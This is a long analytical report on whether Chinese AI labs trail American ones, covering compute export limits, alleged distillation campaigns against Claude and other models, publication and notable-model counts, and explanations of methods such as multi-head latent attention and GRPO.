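The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would take a little over five months to train K2 Thinking and about seven years to train GPT-5. A Chinese lab could therefore train a modest model in one foreign data centre without a licence, but not a model on the scale of the American frontier.

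The same rule formally scrapped most of the Biden administration's January 2025 plan for worldwide chip licensing, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. The law firm also thinks some of the bureau's claims about earlier rentals could be disputed, so it is unclear how many of those rentals were illegal.

### Distillation and the evidence for it

In the simplest form of distillation, a lab sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give the same answers. A lab that owns the teacher can also train the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A rival that buys access over the internet usually gets only the text, but it can still use the teacher to write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

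American labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object to rivals doing so without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese labs allegedly gained access through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges and traced them through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, includes that accusation in its count.

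| Company | Exchanges with Claude alleged by Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agent tasks, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, safe answers to politically sensitive questions |

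Some details are hard to explain as ordinary use. DeepSeek's accounts prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given, which would produce training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The White House warned about the issue in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

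On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of relying on distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They alleged that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. They also argued that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing only that it was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

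None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the charges a deliberate attack on China's AI development. DeepSeek had earlier said that it trained V3 on naturally occurring web data and had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. That statement does not rule out accidental use, since the web contains many of ChatGPT's answers, and it does not cover DeepSeek's later models.

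The evidence of large-scale distillation is strong, although most of it comes from companies that compete with the accused labs. Anthropic also supports export controls and used its findings to argue for them. American developers borrow from Chinese labs too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes them building products on Chinese open models, though Chinese labs publish those models for others to use.

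### How much distillation explains

Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how much their models gained from distillation, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide. Anthropic attributed nearly four times as many exchanges with Claude to MiniMax as to Moonshot, yet MiniMax made none of the Chinese models that were first to pass each American record on the ECI, starting with o3's. Anthropic's counts also leave out other companies' models and any traffic it didn't detect, and they cover different periods.

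The exchanges probably made up a small share of the text a model learns from. If each contained 5,000 tokens, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would come to 144 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the 36 trillion implied for Qwen3-235B. But a small amount of data can have a large effect late in training, when a lab teaches a model to plan, use tools and check its work. The accused labs mostly wanted good examples of long agent tasks, which are scarce and expensive to produce.

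The timing suggests that distillation was not the main reason Chinese labs first caught up. On SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's chart, the gap shrank from about 26 ECI points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies date the alleged distillation campaigns from late 2024, but a Chinese model had already passed GPT-4 in May 2024, and the gap grew during the campaigns' first year. Distillation could still have kept the gap from growing more, and earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed.

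McGuire pointed out that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes in a style similar to Claude Fable's. This fits the accusation, but a model can also pick up Claude's name and habits from text other people have posted online. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought K3's results "impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Chan made a similar point about Chinese models in general, noting that American researchers recognise their published innovations as genuine.

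The best test would be to train the same base model with and without the distilled data, but only the Chinese labs could do that. American labs' new safeguards against distillation provide a rough substitute, since Chinese progress should slow if distillation was essential. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an anonymous source who blamed these safeguards for part of the delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. But the new chip rule came in the same month that Z.ai had planned to release the model, so any further slowdown will be hard to attribute to one cause.

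### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A lab that learns from the leader's outputs might seem bound to stay behind. A model trained only to reproduce another model's answers can at best match them. The lab also has to wait for access to the leader's model. A rival could not openly buy access to a model of Claude Mythos Preview's class until more than three months after Anthropic's staff had one. The rival then needed more time to collect the data and train on it, while Anthropic was already working on the next model.

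A student model that only imitates its teacher can't surpass it, but labs also select which of the teacher's answers to train on. Suppose a teacher solves a programming task in half its attempts and a test can check the result. In eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.5^8, or 99.6%. A lab can discard the failures and train the student only on the successes, and the student may then solve such tasks more reliably than the teacher does in one attempt. This doesn't help with tasks the teacher never solves.

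Reinforcement learning can take a student model further than imitating a teacher's answers, because the student tries tasks itself and learns from whether it succeeded. Anthropic reported that the Chinese labs used Claude partly to generate tasks for this kind of training, and that DeepSeek used it as a grader. Neither use limits the student to the quality of Claude's own answers. Grading is often easier than solving, so a teacher model can grade work that it could not have produced. A student can also learn from several teachers and combine their strengths. The US agencies accused DeepSeek of targeting Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok.

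Distillation doesn't permanently prevent a lab from surpassing the models it learns from, but a lab that depends on it for its newest skills will tend to get them late. Chinese results so far fit this pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one command-line test, but no Chinese model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index. A shortage of compute would produce the same pattern, so these results don't establish which factor is holding Chinese labs back.

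tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate capabilities that China could produce alone, with its own chips, talent and data, from those that depend on the United States. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments and espionage. If it is large, an American slowdown would slow China too. If it is small, Chinese labs could keep going and take the lead.

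### Efficiency, talent and the advantage of following

Scarce chips gave Chinese labs a strong reason to save compute. Much of their work has been on attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. In the standard design, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Chinese labs have built versions in which the model picks out the most relevant tokens or keeps a compressed summary. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke, a chip analyst at Futurum Group, says such methods have cut the complexity of these calculations about tenfold. The saving on a whole training run is smaller because attention is only one part of the model.

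Labs also save memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely. Moonshot built K2 Thinking to run with four bits per parameter, a quarter of the usual 16. Chan notes that American companies use such methods too, but that efficiency is much more central to Chinese research.

Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese research shifted towards compression, more efficient fine-tuning and other ways to use less compute. They also counted how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub to build on them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The timing is consistent with the controls encouraging this work, but Chinese AI was growing quickly anyway, and the study does not show that the controls caused the change.

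Talent is another part of the explanation. Chan reports that up to half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 were Chinese, though some of them work in the United States. Moonshot built K3 with a staff of about 300.

Efficiency alone is unlikely to put China ahead, because Chinese labs publish many of their methods. An American lab can adopt a more efficient form of attention and run it on far more chips. American labs publish less about their best models, so Chinese labs have to work out more for themselves.

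Labs that follow have the advantage of knowing what works. A leading lab may run ten large experiments to find one approach that succeeds, while a follower can start with that approach. Estimates of training compute usually cover only a model's own training, so they miss much of the computing power that followers save.

SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models have taken less time to catch up with each new kind of model. Among reasoning models, R1's May 2025 update took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. Among models built to work as agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time halves with each era, but it bases this trend on three eras, and a drop from 8.5 months to 6 is well short of a halving. SemiAnalysis also measures the time to match the first models of an era, which American labs had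 usually surpassed by then.

### Kimi K3 as a test of the compute argument

A week before Moonshot announced K3, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". K3 then came close to the best American models on some leaderboards. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, pointed to the remark and argued that both export controls and the huge American investment in data centres rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability.

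Taken literally, the remark still held, because K3 was behind the best American models. But the gap was much smaller than a strong version of the compute argument implies, which is good evidence against that version. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, accepted that a small, talented team with strong research had made up for "a lot of the compute deficit". He also noted that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad.

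Patel's second point weakens K3 as a test, because if Moonshot used many advanced chips in Thailand, it had more compute than SemiAnalysis assumed. A clean test would need a reliable figure for K3's training compute and a model trained without help from American labs.

### Serving users and training the next model

The compute shortage may matter more after a lab has built a good model. Somaia thought a small lab might train a frontier model cheaply and still lack the money to run it for customers. At four bits per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes. That nearly fills five of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte chips, leaving little memory for users' requests, and a popular service needs many such groups of chips.

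Releasing open weights partly makes up for a lab's shortage of chips, because other companies can run the model on theirs. Dean Ball of OpenAI attributed about a quarter of China's willingness to release such models to its lack of capacity for serving customers, and called the open-weight strategy an unintended result of American export controls. His figure is a guess, and he works for a competitor, but the explanation is plausible. However, a lab earns less and learns less from its users when they run its model somewhere else.

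McGuire noted that almost all the chips that can run K3 come from American companies, and concluded that China was becoming more reliant on American technology. He expected the American lead to grow over the following year.

The next generation of models will be a better test. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026, but the new chip rule could delay it to early 2027 or later. In the meantime, it has released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it claims performs like models three to four times its size.

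Less frequent releases would increase a lab's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a lab is three months behind at each launch and the frontier moves steadily. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine between launches and averages six. If it releases one every twelve months, its lag grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine. Other Chinese labs' releases would fill some of the gaps, unless the same shortage delayed them too.

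Ahmed's (2026) news analysis for Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. This would be a modest change from some existing estimates. CAISI had already found a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4, and scaling01's trend lines imply that Moonshot will need just under nine months to match Mythos Preview. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* was more pessimistic about the loss of both chips and American models' outputs.

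How long the shortage lasts depends largely on Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies had 41% in 2025, about half of it Huawei's. Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and its smaller rival Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips. Each Ascend chip is much less powerful than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links hundreds into one system, which uses more electricity. Meituan, a Chinese company, trained its large model LongCat 2.0 without Nvidia chips.

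The main bottleneck is manufacturing. Without ASML's most advanced machines, Chinese factories have to make their best chips with older equipment and extra steps, which raises costs and ruins more of the chips. They aim to make five times as many advanced chips within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the kind of machine ASML cannot sell to China, but commercial use is probably years away. Chan expects export controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term, but thinks they could speed up China's chipmaking in the longer term by pushing the country to build its own supply chain.

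## Counts of papers, citations and notable models

China has much less computing power than the United States, but it publishes far more AI research. People who argue that China already leads often cite counts of papers and patents, while those who argue that it trails cite counts of notable models. Both sets of figures usually come from Stanford's AI Index. The table gives Stanford HAI's latest figures.

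| Measure | Year | China | United States | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, share of world total | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work |
| Citations to AI papers, share | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | OpenAlex |
| 100 most-cited AI papers | 2024 | 41 | 46 | OpenAlex |
| AI patents granted, share | 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | European Patent Office database |
| Citations to AI patents, share | 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% | European Patent Office database |
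| Notable models | 2025 | 30 | 50 | Epoch AI |

### Dividing the credit for a shared paper

If a paper has two authors in Beijing, one in London and one in California, whole counting gives China, Britain and the United States 1 each, so the paper adds 3 to the total. Fractional counting divides one credit among the countries in proportion to their authors, so China gets 0.5, and Britain and the United States get 0.25 each. A third method gives all the credit to the lead author's country.

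Stanford HAI uses whole counting for papers and notable models, so one American among twenty authors is enough to give the US full credit. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, uses fractional counting in its Critical Technology Tracker because whole counting favours papers with many authors. ASPI's *Methodology* splits a paper's credit equally among its authors, then splits each author's share among the institutions they list. On a five-author paper, each author gets 0.2, and an author who lists two institutions passes 0.1 to each.

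The counting method can change how large a lead looks. Suppose one country takes part in 60 highly cited papers and another in 50, and 20 of these are joint papers with equal numbers of authors from each country. Whole counting gives 60 to 50, a lead of 20%. Fractional counting gives 50 to 40, a lead of 25%.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that US–Chinese collaborations made up 24% of both countries' highly cited AI publications in 2019. Collaboration between the two countries in critical technologies peaked that year, according to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, so the method of counting joint papers probably matters less to the US–China comparison now.

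### Papers and citations

Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put China's share at 23.2% in 2023. The recorded share fell to 17.8% in 2024 because of missing data. The share of papers with no known country almost doubled that year, probably because OpenAlex changed how it records authors' institutions.

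| Share of AI papers | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% |
| Country unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% |
| China, leaving out unknowns | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| United States, leaving out unknowns | 11.6% | 12.0% |

Among papers with a known country, China's share did not change and the US share rose slightly. This assumes that papers without a known country come from roughly the same mix of countries as the rest.

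The definition of an AI paper matters even more. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* cites a white paper by two Shanghai institutions and a research arm of the publisher Springer Nature, which counted 273,900 Chinese AI publications in 2024. That is more than Stanford HAI's worldwide total, and about six times the roughly 46,000 papers implied by China's share of that total. Stanford HAI counts only English-language papers that OpenAlex classes as computer science. The white paper focused on AI in scientific research, so it probably included many papers from fields such as chemistry and medicine.

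China leads in all of these counts, but the size of its lead varies. Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, also uses OpenAlex but selects papers differently, and finds that China appeared on about twice as large a share of AI papers as the United States in 2025. According to UKSG's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025), the research data company Digital Science used another database, Dimensions, and also put China well ahead.

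China also leads in total citations, but by a smaller margin. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers suggests that the average American paper received about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. The ratio was nearly the same in 2023 and 2024, although the missing data make it approximate.

### The most-cited papers

The American lead among the 100 most-cited papers of each year shrank from 31 papers to 5 in three years.

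| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

China's jump in 2024 may be partly due to whole counting, which gives each place full credit for any paper with an author there. The ten highest-ranked places had 127 credits between them in 2023 and 155 in 2024, so more of the top papers had authors in several places. China's share of those credits stayed at about 27%, while the American share fell from 39% to 30%. By this measure, the gap narrowed in 2024 mostly because the American share fell.

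Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. Some of those papers probably have mainland authors too, so the combined total could be anywhere from 41 to 56. China would be ahead of the United States if that total were 47 or more.

ASPI, by contrast, found China ahead in 69 of 74 technologies, based on counts of papers from 2021 to 2025 that were in the top 10% by citations for their year in the Web of Science database. That was up from 66 in the previous update, and one of the three gains was natural language processing, the field that language models come from, where the United States had been narrowly ahead. In machine learning, China published more than three times as many of these highly cited papers as the next country and had at least eight of the ten leading institutions.

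Anyone can use a published method, so ASPI overstates what the papers show when it calls this a high "monopoly risk". ASPI presents the measure as an indicator of future capability, not of who has the best technology now.

The results differ mainly because ASPI counts the most cited 10% of papers, while Stanford HAI counts only the top 100, or about one paper in 2,600. China has a very large lead in the top 10%, while the United States still has a small lead in the top 100. The databases and counting methods also differ, but they are unlikely to be the main reason. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* used OpenAlex and whole counting, as Stanford HAI does, and still found China ahead in the top 10%.

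In 2024, the Nature Index, compiled by part of the group that owns the journal *Nature*, ranked the United States first in AI research. Ling reported in the *South China Morning Post* that six of the ten fastest-rising institutions from 2019 to 2023 were Chinese, but that China was less connected to international research networks.

### Authorship at leading conferences

AI researchers present much of their best work at conferences, which accept only a minority of submissions. CSET tracked 13 leading conferences and found that China's share of their papers rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. China has since matched or passed the United States at two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML.

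| Conference | What was counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | Author entries | 3,106 | 4,639 |
| ICML 2025 | Author entries | 5,521 | 5,920 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Lead authors | 2,152 | 1,810 |
| ICLR 2026 | Credits for papers chosen for talks | 158 | 222 |

The ICML figures come from Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* and *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. The American lead fell from 49% to 7% in one year. The figures count author entries, so a paper with ten authors has ten times the weight of a paper with one, and the results also depend on the size of each country's research teams.

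The Economist analysed NeurIPS 2025 papers and found that, for the first time, more had lead authors based in China than in either America or Europe. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) also found that China had become the largest contributor.

At ICLR 2026, Chinese institutions had the most papers, but American ones had 40.5% of the papers that organisers chose for talks, against 28.8% for China. These figures are less reliable than the others because their source, BestHub's *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers*, seems to have counted a paper once for each institution involved. They still fit the pattern in citations, where China's lead is smaller among the most selective groups of papers.

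### Patents

Patent offices granted about 98,000 AI patents to China in 2024 and 16,000 to the United States. Standards for granting patents differ between countries, so patent counts are a weak measure of each country's useful inventions.

Patents cite earlier patents they build on, and the United States leads in these citations. Its patents received just over half of all citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024. Ten years after publication, about 19% of American patents had never been cited, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. Researchers dispute how well patent citations track technological value. Inventors in every country mostly cite patents from home, although American filings often cite Chinese patents, and do so much more than Chinese filings cite American ones.

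### What makes a model notable

Stanford's model counts come from Epoch AI's database, which includes only models that have reliable documentation, learn from data and have actually been trained. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* defines a model in the database as notable if it meets any of six criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | More than 5,000 | Hardly at all |
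| Training cost | More than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater | Many labs do not publish costs, so someone has to estimate them |
| Use | More than one million monthly active users | Companies decide which user figures to publish |
| State of the art | Probably the best model at the time for a task of real interest | Deciding which tasks are of real interest, and what counts as evidence |
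| Historical significance | As important as the criteria above | Weighing reviews, textbooks and later models' debts to it |
| Staff discretion | At least as notable as the other models | Entirely a matter of judgement |

A model normally counts as state of the art if it sets a record on a recognised benchmark. Epoch AI recognises a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, if at least three research groups have made ten submissions between them, or if it formed a key part of a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. If there is no benchmark, staff can accept other evidence, such as a good study of users' preferences. They accepted GraphCast, a weather model, based on a comparison with other models' forecasts.

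A model can qualify as notable through citations, use or cost without containing a new idea. A company could pass the cost threshold by training a larger version of its last model with the same methods, or pass a million users by putting an ordinary model into a popular app. Conversely, Epoch AI gives the example of a paper on how game-playing programs improve with scale, which does not qualify because it had few citations, used small models and did not try to set a record. Such research can matter a great deal to later models without adding to a country's count.

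The cost criterion also works against models that are cheap to train. If the most expensive model so far cost more than $560 million, a model trained for the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 would not qualify by cost. It would have to meet another criterion, which V3 easily could but a less famous, equally efficient model might not.

Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* required only 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion. The newer criteria raise the threshold to 5,000 citations, which makes it harder for university models to qualify, and add a cost criterion, which makes it easier for expensive company models. Epoch AI's data page still gives the 1,000-citation threshold, so two versions of the definition are in circulation.

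### Fifty models against thirty

For 2024, the 2025 edition of the AI Index lists 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. For 2025, the 2026 edition lists 50, 30 and two. The Next Web (2026) concluded that China's count had doubled while America's had grown more slowly, but the two sets of figures come from different versions of the database.

Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. The 2025 edition counted 58 models from 2024 across the three regions, but by February 2026 the database had 98 from that year in total. Using the updated data, Stanford HAI reports that every major region had fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. China's revised 2024 figure must therefore have been above 30, more than double the figure in the 2025 edition.

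The 2025 figures will probably rise too. Epoch AI usually adds the most prominent models within days, but others can take months. It finds new models partly through news coverage, so Chinese models that get little attention in English may be more likely to be added late.

Frequent releases also raise a country's total. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven. DeepSeek had four, and Moonshot and Z.ai had three each. A developer's count doesn't measure how good its models are, so the national totals of 50 and 30 show little about how far apart the two countries' best models are.

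### Biases in the counts

Researchers tend to cite work from their own country, which affects large and small producers differently. Suppose every paper cites the same number of others and authors reserve a fraction h of their citations for compatriots. Then

citation share = h × p + (1 − h) × m,

where p is the country's share of papers and m is the share of citations it would get if nationality made no difference. With made-up figures of p = 30%, m = 20% and h = 40%, the country's citation share is 24%. A country with the same m but only 12% of papers would get about 17%. Home citation therefore pulls each country's citation share towards its share of papers, which helps China and hurts the United States. CSET's finding that American papers led in citations from abroad is consistent with this, though it covers research only up to 2019.

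Incentives to publish also raise Chinese counts. The Economist notes that scientists in China often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that the country's open-source culture may encourage them to publish. They therefore have more reason to submit results that an American working at a company might never write up.

Secrecy lowers American counts of papers and citations. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022, but seven in 2023 and six in 2024, and Stanford HAI links the decline to labs publishing less and disclosing fewer details. The United States is more exposed than China because companies wrote 16.5% of its AI papers in 2023, compared with 8% in China. Secrecy affects counts of notable models less, since a closed model can qualify without a research paper. In 2025, developers released 45 of the 95 notable models through an API, a service that lets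 other programs send requests to the model.

Stanford HAI's paper counts cover only English-language publications, so they omit research published in Chinese. Unlike incentives and secrecy, this omission probably makes the AI Index understate China's lead in the total number of papers. It probably has little effect on the top 100, because papers in Chinese can rarely get enough citations worldwide to be included.

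Citations also take years to build up, so they are slow evidence in a debate over whether a country is four months behind or eight. One edition of the AI Index counted 59 American papers among the 100 most cited from 2022, and the next edition counted 58. Poleg waits three years before comparing highly cited papers, so the series ends in 2022. ASPI compares each paper only with others from the same year, which is fairer to new work, but its ranking of last year's papers still rests on few citations.

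Combining the counts into one score does not remove these problems, and the result also depends on the weights chosen. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) gives the United States 68.1 points and China 59.4 on an index that draws partly on Stanford's figures. Policy and governance account for 3.6 points of the 8.7-point American lead, more than the 2.9 from technical performance.

### Why the papers and the models point different ways

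Universities write most AI papers, and companies build nearly all notable models. In 2024, academic institutions produced 68% of the papers whose origin was known. In 2025, they produced one notable model on their own, while companies produced 87. China's large and growing university system can therefore put the country far ahead in papers even if its companies lack the chips and money to train as many large models. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web.

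China comes close to the United States in the most-cited papers because universities still produce most of them, and because American companies have stopped publishing much of the work that used to compete with university papers. Producing a very large number of good papers also gives a country more chances at an exceptional one, even if its average paper is cited less.

Counts of notable models favour the country whose labs reach a result first or spend the most. A Chinese lab that matched every American record one month late would never qualify as state of the art on those benchmarks, although its models would be almost as good. Its models could still qualify as notable through cost or use, but American companies usually spend more. Meanwhile, China's researchers could go on publishing more papers than America's.

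## What counts as a breakthrough and which country gets the credit

The common claim that American labs invent and Chinese labs copy is about breakthroughs, so counts of papers and models can't settle it. People use "breakthrough" for at least five different things: inventing a method that others adopt, showing a new capability first, cutting costs sharply, reproducing a result that a rival kept secret, and releasing a product that changes the market.

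| Kind of breakthrough | American examples | Chinese examples |
|---|---|---|
| New method that others adopt | Transformer, scaling laws, learning from human feedback | Multi-head latent attention, GRPO |
| Capability shown for the first time | Reasoning in o1, AI proofs of famous conjectures | Perhaps a perfect score on the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad |
| Large fall in cost | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek V2 and V3 |
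| Independent replication of a secret result | Google's first reasoning model | DeepSeek R1 |
| Release that changes the market | ChatGPT | DeepSeek R1 |

The American lead is clearest in new capabilities. Two Chinese companies reported perfect Olympiad scores in 2026, but these extended the gold-medal results that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had achieved a year earlier. China's best claims are in cost, replication and, since 2024, methods.

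### Four results from American companies

In 2017, eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind all the leading language models. Earlier designs mostly read text one token at a time. A transformer uses attention to compare all the tokens with each other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. A group based mainly in Montreal had already used attention for translation in 2014.

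The same year, OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human preferences. People compare two attempts at a task, and one model learns to predict which attempt they will prefer. A second model learns to produce attempts that the first scores highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

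OpenAI's scaling laws, from January 2020, describe how a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls as training compute C grows:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The gain is small but predictable, so a lab can estimate how good a larger model will be before paying for it. In 2024, OpenAI showed with o1 that a model's answers also improve with more reinforcement learning and more time to think.

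### How DeepSeek made attention cheaper

For every earlier token in a text, a transformer stores a key, which it uses to compare tokens, and a value, which is the information the token passes on. It stores a separate pair for each of its attention heads, which make different comparisons in parallel. In long texts, these keys and values take up much of a chip's memory.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024. The model stores one short vector c for each token and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed:

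c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c.

Here h is the model's current representation of the token, k and v hold the keys and values for all the heads, and the three W matrices are learned in training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes a small separate key for the token's position, because the position encoding does not work with this compression.

DeepSeek V3 has 128 attention heads, with 128 numbers in each key and value. Ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while MLA stores 576, less than 2% as many. Models with fewer heads save less. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts MLA's memory use at 5 to 13% of the usual amount.

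Google researchers had already worked on the same problem. In 2019, Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had all the attention heads share one key and value. Colleagues later gave each group of heads its own shared key and value. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's methods, notes that sharing can reduce accuracy and credits MLA with avoiding this. The French company Mistral used MLA in its Mistral Large 3, but OpenAI kept Google's grouped version in its open-weight gpt-oss models, released more than a year after MLA.

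DeepSeek's sparse attention, from September 2025, reduces the number of comparisons the main model makes between tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small "lightning indexer" that gives every earlier token a rough relevance score. The main model then compares the current token with only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. For the last token of a 131,072-token text, that is one sixty-fourth of the usual comparisons. Over the whole text it is about one thirty-second, because early tokens have few tokens before them. The indexer still checks every pair, but each check takes much less computation.

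DeepSeek added this design to an existing model. It first trained the indexer alone on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. It then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality, and the new model scored four points higher than the old one on one outside test of long texts.

Sparse attention was an old idea by then. *ADIndex* (2026), a paper on indexers, cites OpenAI's Sparse Transformers from 2019 and Longformer from 2020. Those designs mostly used fixed patterns, such as attending to nearby tokens, whereas DeepSeek's indexer chooses tokens by their content. The idea has spread among Chinese companies. Meituan's *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) cites both DeepSeek's design and a related one from Moonshot. The closed American labs publish too little about their models for outsiders to tell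 whether they use it.

### Reinforcement learning without a value model

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the Chinese method with the clearest record of use in the West. DeepSeek published it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a version of PPO that needs fewer computing resources. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that OpenAI introduced in 2017.

PPO trains the language model to repeat answers that turn out better than expected. The expectation comes from a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the language model. GRPO removes the value model. It has the language model answer the same question several times and uses the group's average score as the expectation. The advantage of answer i, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

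Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores,

where rᵢ is the answer's own score.

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question 16 times and gets it right 4 times, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so each of the rare right answers has a larger effect than each wrong one. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the group.

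The saving has a drawback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that labs often generate far more answers per question with GRPO than with PPO. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question in its first GRPO experiments. Comparing answers with each other was not entirely new, since researchers in Amsterdam had used a similar average in 2019.

Western researchers adopted GRPO quickly after R1 made it famous. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a Meta project that used GRPO to train a model to fix software. The model solved 41% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and R1's success, but uses DAPO, a variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that skips groups of answers that are all right or all wrong.

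### What R1 revealed

OpenAI had announced that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the details of its method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave a detailed public account of how to train such a model.

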